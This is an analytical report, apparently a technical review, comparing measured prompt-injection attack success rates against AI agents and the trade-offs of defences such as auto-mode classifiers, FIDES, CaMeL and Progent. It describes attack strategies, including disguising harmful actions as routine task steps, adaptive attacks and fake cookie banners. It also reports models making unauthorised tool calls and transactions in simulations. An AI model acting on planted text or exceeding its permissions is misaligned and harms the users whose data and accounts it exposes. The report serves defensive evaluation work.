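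OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar progress on two tests of indirect injection. In the first, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so this test partly measures how well Astra learned to resist a familiar attacker. The second test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

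OpenAI's results also depend heavily on who is attacking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded. Sol was thus about 75 times as vulnerable to text that arrived through a tool, the route that matters for trust between tools, as it was to direct attacks.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks based on real cases to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attackers succeeded 34.9% of the time on average against the 21 models first tested. In the November 2026 ranking, which includes several newer models, their success rate ranged from 2.4% against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% against Grok 4.5. It was 15.2% against Meta's Muse Wonder.

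The three sources overlap on a few models:

| Model | Anthropic's figures, via Schneier | Gray Swan's attacks, via OpenAI | Office tasks, from PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% | 7.6% |

The tests use different attacks and settings, so the rows don't measure the same thing, and a single percentage means little without details of its test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times as often in PromptArmor's test as in Anthropic's. Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5 but did no better. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is too small to rank them, since PromptArmor's margins of error are about four percentage points each way.

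Anthropic, OpenAI and PromptArmor have opposing commercial interests, but they agree that the best recent models resist most attacks and that none of those in the table resists all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and benefit from low attack success rates. PromptArmor sells protection against AI risks and advertises its test as having the highest success rates against leading models.

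The figures for repeated attempts contain another useful detail. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. This is probably because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries. An attacker who has found a weak scenario can therefore expect to succeed much more often than average.

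### Cheaper models and better disguises

Companies that run agents in large numbers often choose cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models by how often hostile text led them to attempt an unauthorised tool call. The twelve cheaper models had a mean rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the mean of 0.189 for the fifteen flagship models.

The test environment prevented any real damage, so these are attempts, not breaches. The two groups also overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no unauthorised attempts and GLM-5.2 made them in 8.7% of trials, but some of the other flagship models had high rates. The source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and the author assigned models to the cheaper group by their cost, without evidence of what any company uses. He also offers ScopeGate, the program that checks each call, which is more valuable if models are unreliable.

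Another part of his data shows how much the wording of an attack matters. A crude version asked for a dangerous action, while a second version presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. With the second version, the rate of attempts rose from zero to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model, and from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large. A developer who tested only the crude version would have thought both models nearly safe.

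If the model is the only boundary, replacing it with a cheaper one removes much of the protection, even though the tools and permissions stay the same. A low score in one test also may not carry over to another. GLM-5.2 had such a score, but PromptArmor's attacks on it succeeded 39.0% of the time.

Models can also misuse their tools when no outsider is involved. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts. It compared models with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra leaked data at about the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%).

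A policy of this kind resembles a boundary, but it is only text in the prompt and depends on the model to follow it. When the model does stop to ask for approval, the check still depends on the user reading the question.

### None of 720 attempts

Anthropic bases a claim about auto mode on tests by Trajectory Labs, a company it commissioned to try 72 indirect injection scenarios on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The tests used the versions available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have done something irreversible in real life, such as stealing data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model.

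| Product and mode | Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | The same three | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In the second row, an average of 0.09% over three models is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models therefore resisted almost every attack without help, leaving about two for the classifier and its related safeguards to stop. The test is good evidence for the models but provides very little evidence about auto mode. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it reduced the number of successful attacks on Sol from about 137 to 42.

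The comparison between companies has several weaknesses. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so the attacks were new to all the models in the test but not equally well suited to each. Anthropic says OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic paid for the test and sells the product that did best in it.

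A separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier harder. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to judge harmful actions even if Claude would never have proposed them. At first it missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic then gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Apollo had kept secret.

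It is tempting to multiply the rates. If hostile text gets past the model 0.2% of the time and the classifier misses 7% of harmful actions, the combined rate would be

0.002 × 0.07 = 0.00014

or about one in 7,000. But this assumes that the two failures are independent, and an attacker will try to make them coincide. A command that looks like a normal part of the task is more likely to get past both. The classifier doesn't read the outsider's text, which removes one way of fooling both at once. It does have to judge a command that the outsider designed to look ordinary.

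### A zero and a successful attack

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays Johann Rehberger's report that an adaptive attack on auto mode works 80% of the time. This came less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result of zero in 720, and both results can be correct.

One reason is that they describe different attacks. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of 72 scenarios succeeded, none of them tuned against Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger looked for one method that would work on that system, then measured how often it did. The average success rate for one set of attacks doesn't limit how often an attack outside the set can succeed, as the developers of the twelve defences had discovered a year earlier.

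The attacks also differ in kind. Willison added a correction a few days later, after a reader pointed out that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. The agent's environment led to the harm, and the model never followed instructions planted by an outsider. A test of resistance to planted instructions would have missed this weakness even with thousands more attempts.

The zero is also less precise than it looks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

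p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, the upper limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the runs of each scenario always agreed, there would be only 72 independent results and the upper limit would be about 4%. The true rate for attacks of this type is probably well below that, given how few succeeded without auto mode.

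How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 is several models old, so these rates are out of date, but they show that testing it only on code would have missed its weakness in the graphical interface.

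Before Rehberger's report, Willison had asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious package if the project's instructions made installing it look routine. He has since endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

For a single user, a current model with a classifier is clearly a better reviewer than the person clicking "approve", and for many tasks it may be good enough. An attacker with many targets faces different odds. Suppose an outsider sends a hostile invitation to 10,000 people whose agents can read a calendar and run commands, and each attempt has the 0.2% success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5. The expected number of successes is

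10,000 × 0.002 = 20

With 15 attempts at each person and the measured rate of 2.0%, the number is 200. Invitations cost almost nothing to send, so the attacker can ignore the failures. Auto mode would lower both numbers, but nobody has yet measured by how much against attackers who adapt to it.

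## What separation costs and what it fails to stop

A host that enforces a rule against taking commands from invitations will refuse a stranger's command no matter how many invitations the stranger sends. But such rules also block some of the work that users want done, and supporters of equal tools doubt that an agent bound by them would still be useful. Most of the evidence on both points comes from a test called AgentDojo.

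### How AgentDojo keeps score

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulate four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. An agent has 97 ordinary tasks to do there, such as paying a bill stored in a file. To simulate an attack, the researchers put hostile text in something the agent will read, with a goal such as sending money to an outsider. They pair every task with every attack goal in the same setting:

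(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 attack cases

Each agent gets three scores:

- **Task success** is the share of the 97 tasks it completes when nobody attacks.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- **Attack success** is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An ordinary program computes the scores by checking the agent's answer and the simulated accounts and files. The researchers avoided a language model judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

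### The 2025 designs on GPT-4o

The FIDES, RTBAS and Progent papers all report tests with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they are the most direct comparisons with an undefended agent.

| Design | Source of the figures | Change in task success | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 34 points lower | From 152 to 0 |
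| RTBAS | Zhong and colleagues | 7 or 10 points lower, depending on the screener | None that broke its rules |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | Little change | From 39.9% to 1.0% |
| Progent | *AGENTCAP* | 13 points lower | From 45.6% to about 5% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for an undefended agent, counting the four settings equally. Costa and colleagues' headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent, which completed about 42%, had to obey the same rules without FIDES's method of hiding untrusted text.

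Refused calls explain only about 11 of the 34 points that FIDES lost. When the researchers switched off the rules and kept the hidden variables, FIDES completed only 61% of tasks. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables' names or failed to ask the quarantined model for what it needed. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without the rules was only 6.3 points behind an ordinary agent using the same model. Newer models should therefore lose fewer points to the hidden variables, though they would still have calls refused.

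RTBAS's losses were concentrated in Slack tasks, many of which involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents. It completed only 22% or 33% of these tasks, depending on the screener, but did slightly better than the undefended agent on office and travel tasks. The test also skipped every doubtful call instead of asking the user, so RTBAS would have completed more tasks if a user had approved the legitimate calls.

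Other teams have rerun CaMeL and consistently found that it protects well but completes fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while Progent completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL protected best overall but had the largest loss of task success on four of the five.

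Scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these designs. The attack success rate against Progent is 1.0% according to its developers, 3.8% in *SecureClaw* and about 5% in *AGENTCAP*. Ma and colleagues measured 7.7% using a smaller model and attacks adapted to the defence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports zero, using handwritten policies. Even for the undefended GPT-4o agent, the rate varies from 25.2% in one paper to 45.6% in another, because the teams used different attack texts and versions of AgentDojo. When a design would normally consult the user, RTBAS's developers refused the call, while Progent's approved every request.

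### Newer models

The most favourable recent result for separation is in *AGENTCAP*, which tested GPT-5.4 on a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. Attack success fell from 33.2% to zero, while task success fell by only 7.2 points. But the researchers wrote their policies after reading descriptions of the tasks, whereas a real policy has to handle requests nobody has foreseen. They have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

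A boundary adds less when the model already resists the attack. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. DRIFT, a defence that holds the agent to an initial plan, cut the same model's task success from 70.2% to 45.6%.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two recent models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. None of the attacks succeeded, even without a defence. A strict list of approved payees blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also refused a legitimate payment to a new payee. That one refusal lowered task success from 100% to 80%, a large drop because the test contained few distinct tasks.

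These results weaken the case for using separation to stop familiar attacks. They are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, which are the main reason to want a rule that doesn't depend on the model. Ma and colleagues showed the difference with PIGuard, a filter that looks for hostile text. It stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could learn from earlier attempts. CaMeL and another system, which both track where data came from, avoid this weakness if their policies are correct, because rewording a stranger's text does not change its source.

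### A test in which every plan has to change

AgentDojo may make designs that plan in advance look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

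| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security has no practical value here because it completed no tasks, and an agent that was switched off would get the same scores. Progent lost most of its usefulness because its policies became too narrow. The agent had about 33 tools, and over long tasks Progent made more and more mistakes about which ones the agent needed, until it had blocked nearly all the useful ones.

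The test is a worst case by design. Most people probably make some requests that an agent can plan in advance and some that it can't. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed the usual remedy for a doubtful call. Still, a result of zero is what one would expect from CaMeL, which plans everything in advance.

Enforcement can also help an agent. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, added a rule checker called FORGE to airline customer service agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because the checker showed agents which rule they had broken and let them try again. Following the rules was part of the job in this case, so breaking them was itself a failure.

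### Extra time and tokens

Checking a rule takes almost no time. *AGENTCAP* measured less than a fifth of a millisecond per check. Extra calls to language models and repeated attempts after a refusal add more overhead.

*ToolFence* found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because CaMeL has to write a program, rewrite it if it fails and call a second model to read untrusted text. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks data inside an agent's command shell, took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens than a less strict set-up on office-style tasks. On command-line tasks, it took 34% longer and used 24% more tokens. These figures cover only the runs that finished.

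The choice of design affects token use much more when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a system based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and one based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-based system uses more because it sends the full history back to its planner at every step, which lets it respond to what it finds, while the CaMeL-based system plans only once.

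### Why useful tasks fail

The simplest rule stops an agent from doing anything consequential once it has read untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent without FIDES's method of hiding text, and task success fell from 83.7% to 33.2%. When they checked individual actions and arguments instead, success rose to 62.5%. Attack success was below 1% either way, so the stricter rule lowered task success by 29 points without stopping noticeably more attacks.

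Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how such labels spread. They measured the loss as

loss = tool calls that introduce or carry a restrictive label ÷ all tool calls

Suppose a single agent makes 20 calls and the third brings in restricted data. If labels can only become stricter, every call from the third onward is restricted, which is 18 of the 20, or 90%. Dividing the work among several agents reduces this share, because only the agents that receive the data become restricted.

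In the simulations, the loss was smallest when agents could communicate directly instead of passing data through others. But the number of connections to monitor then grows quickly. If every agent is connected to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement eliminated the loss. The simulations used no language models, so they do not show whether real agents would still work well together.

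Some tasks are still easy to do under separation, such as the earlier request to summarise three e-mails and send the result to a named person on Slack. The planner never reads the e-mails, so a malicious one can't make it add a recipient or an extra tool call.

Separation breaks a banking task in AgentDojo, in which the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely. The agent has to read the file to get the instructions, but reading it makes the conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks any payment. Costa and colleagues think this is correct, since an outsider might have written the notice, but a tenant whose rent has gone up would still have to change the payment by hand.

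By their classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way. Only 6 need a new plan, because an agent can sometimes prepare for several possible answers. When Garby and colleagues tested their own agent on the banking tasks, they found that a few types of task also make developers relax the rules.

Separation tends to do the most harm to the tasks that most need protection. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they let outside text determine what the agent does. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action to that text, and at most 63.9% of the time for more precise requests. "Take care of it", the request in the calendar attack, is the riskier kind. Progent held attack success to 11% or less even for these requests, but often by allowing only tools that read, which also prevented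 the agent from doing the task.

### The work of writing rules

Someone also has to write down what each tool does and which arguments matter. CaMeL needs the exact format of each tool's results as well, because it writes its program before it receives any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extended CaMeL to teams of agents, had to add this information to every tool description in its two benchmarks, and calls this a modest, one-time job. It is one-time only if the tools stay the same, and more than a third of the Claude and ChatGPT connectors that PromptArmor tracked changed within about six weeks.

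Rules can also conflict. *AGENTCAP* includes a program that checks policies before use. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, it found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule prohibited combining the two. Eight permissions form 28 pairs, while AgentDojo's 70 tools would form 2,415. A program can check every pair quickly, but a person still has to decide which to allow.

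### What gets through anyway

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any orders. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. Anyone who can inflate the rating can cause the booking, and no separating design would prevent this, because the user asked for a decision based on that number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a similar problem with cookie banners. If the plan includes closing them, a hostile page can display a fake one for the agent to click. The system's extra checks could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary work.

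With GPT-4o, about 5% of attacks still succeeded against AgentCap. *AGENTCAP* sorts them into three groups:

- Some attacks only wanted the agent to write something false or harmful in its answer, so there was no tool call to block.
- Some put a harmful value in an argument that the policy did not protect.
- Some used a protected argument, but the value came from a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

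Answers to the user are a weak point in other systems too. The few attacks that FORGE failed to stop concerned the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check. FORGE also cannot block an action that bypasses the software it monitors, such as a program opening its own network connection.

Labels are hard to get completely right. In one of RTBAS's tests, hostile instructions were in text that counted as the user's own, and the system therefore trusted them. *SecureClaw* measured the effect of missing labels by leaving some private fields unprotected at random:

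| Private fields left unprotected | Attacked cases that leaked private data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 17.1% |

A small error rate causes a larger rate of leaks because one task can involve many fields. An automatic labeler found 99.2% of the private fields, but found all of them in only 88% of tasks. Marking too many fields did much less harm. When the researchers marked up to 20% of the harmless fields as private, nothing leaked and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. When in doubt, marking a field is therefore the better choice, at least in a system like this one, where the agent can still pass on a value it can't read.

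The perfect security scores also depend on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. Real developers have no list of where attacks will appear.

Finally, users can approve a harmful flow. Shi and colleagues found that Progent stopped every attack when a person reviewed the first policy and each later expansion, and removed any unsuitable rules. Few users would read policies so closely, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Careless approval is less dangerous with Progent than with a plain approval prompt, because Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test that approved every expansion, though that test used a fixed set of attacks.

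### Who uses separation?

About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request that exposed private data in Invariant Labs' attack. The mode needs no labels or policies, but it is useless to someone who wants the agent to change code. The other 83% may need the agent to write, or may never have considered the setting.

Rules about where data may flow are at an earlier stage than Anthropic's auto mode, which went from a research preview to the default for most Claude Code plans in less than five months. Microsoft's version of FIDES in Agent Framework and the GitHub command-line agent that uses trust labels were experimental when Microsoft described them in 2026. Most hosts still trust a connector based only on whether it is installed.

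Supporters of equal tools say separation has been adopted slowly because it makes agents less useful, which is also why Anthropic objects to isolating Claude from the user's files. A survey by Li and colleagues, who have no stake in that argument, supports it. They reviewed recent papers from leading AI and security conferences and found that 79% of the work was on defences, almost none of which they considered ready for practical use.

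Supporters of separation put more of the blame on the surrounding software and, like Roy Paz of LayerX, on the companies that make it. Costa and colleagues had to add labels to AgentDojo themselves. They expect planners that are given the rules to complete more tasks within them.

Both explanations are plausible, and they reinforce each other. Without a standard label for who wrote a calendar entry, a cautious host has to block many actions its user wants. A classifier like the one in auto mode needs no such label, so a company can add it without waiting for others to change their connectors.
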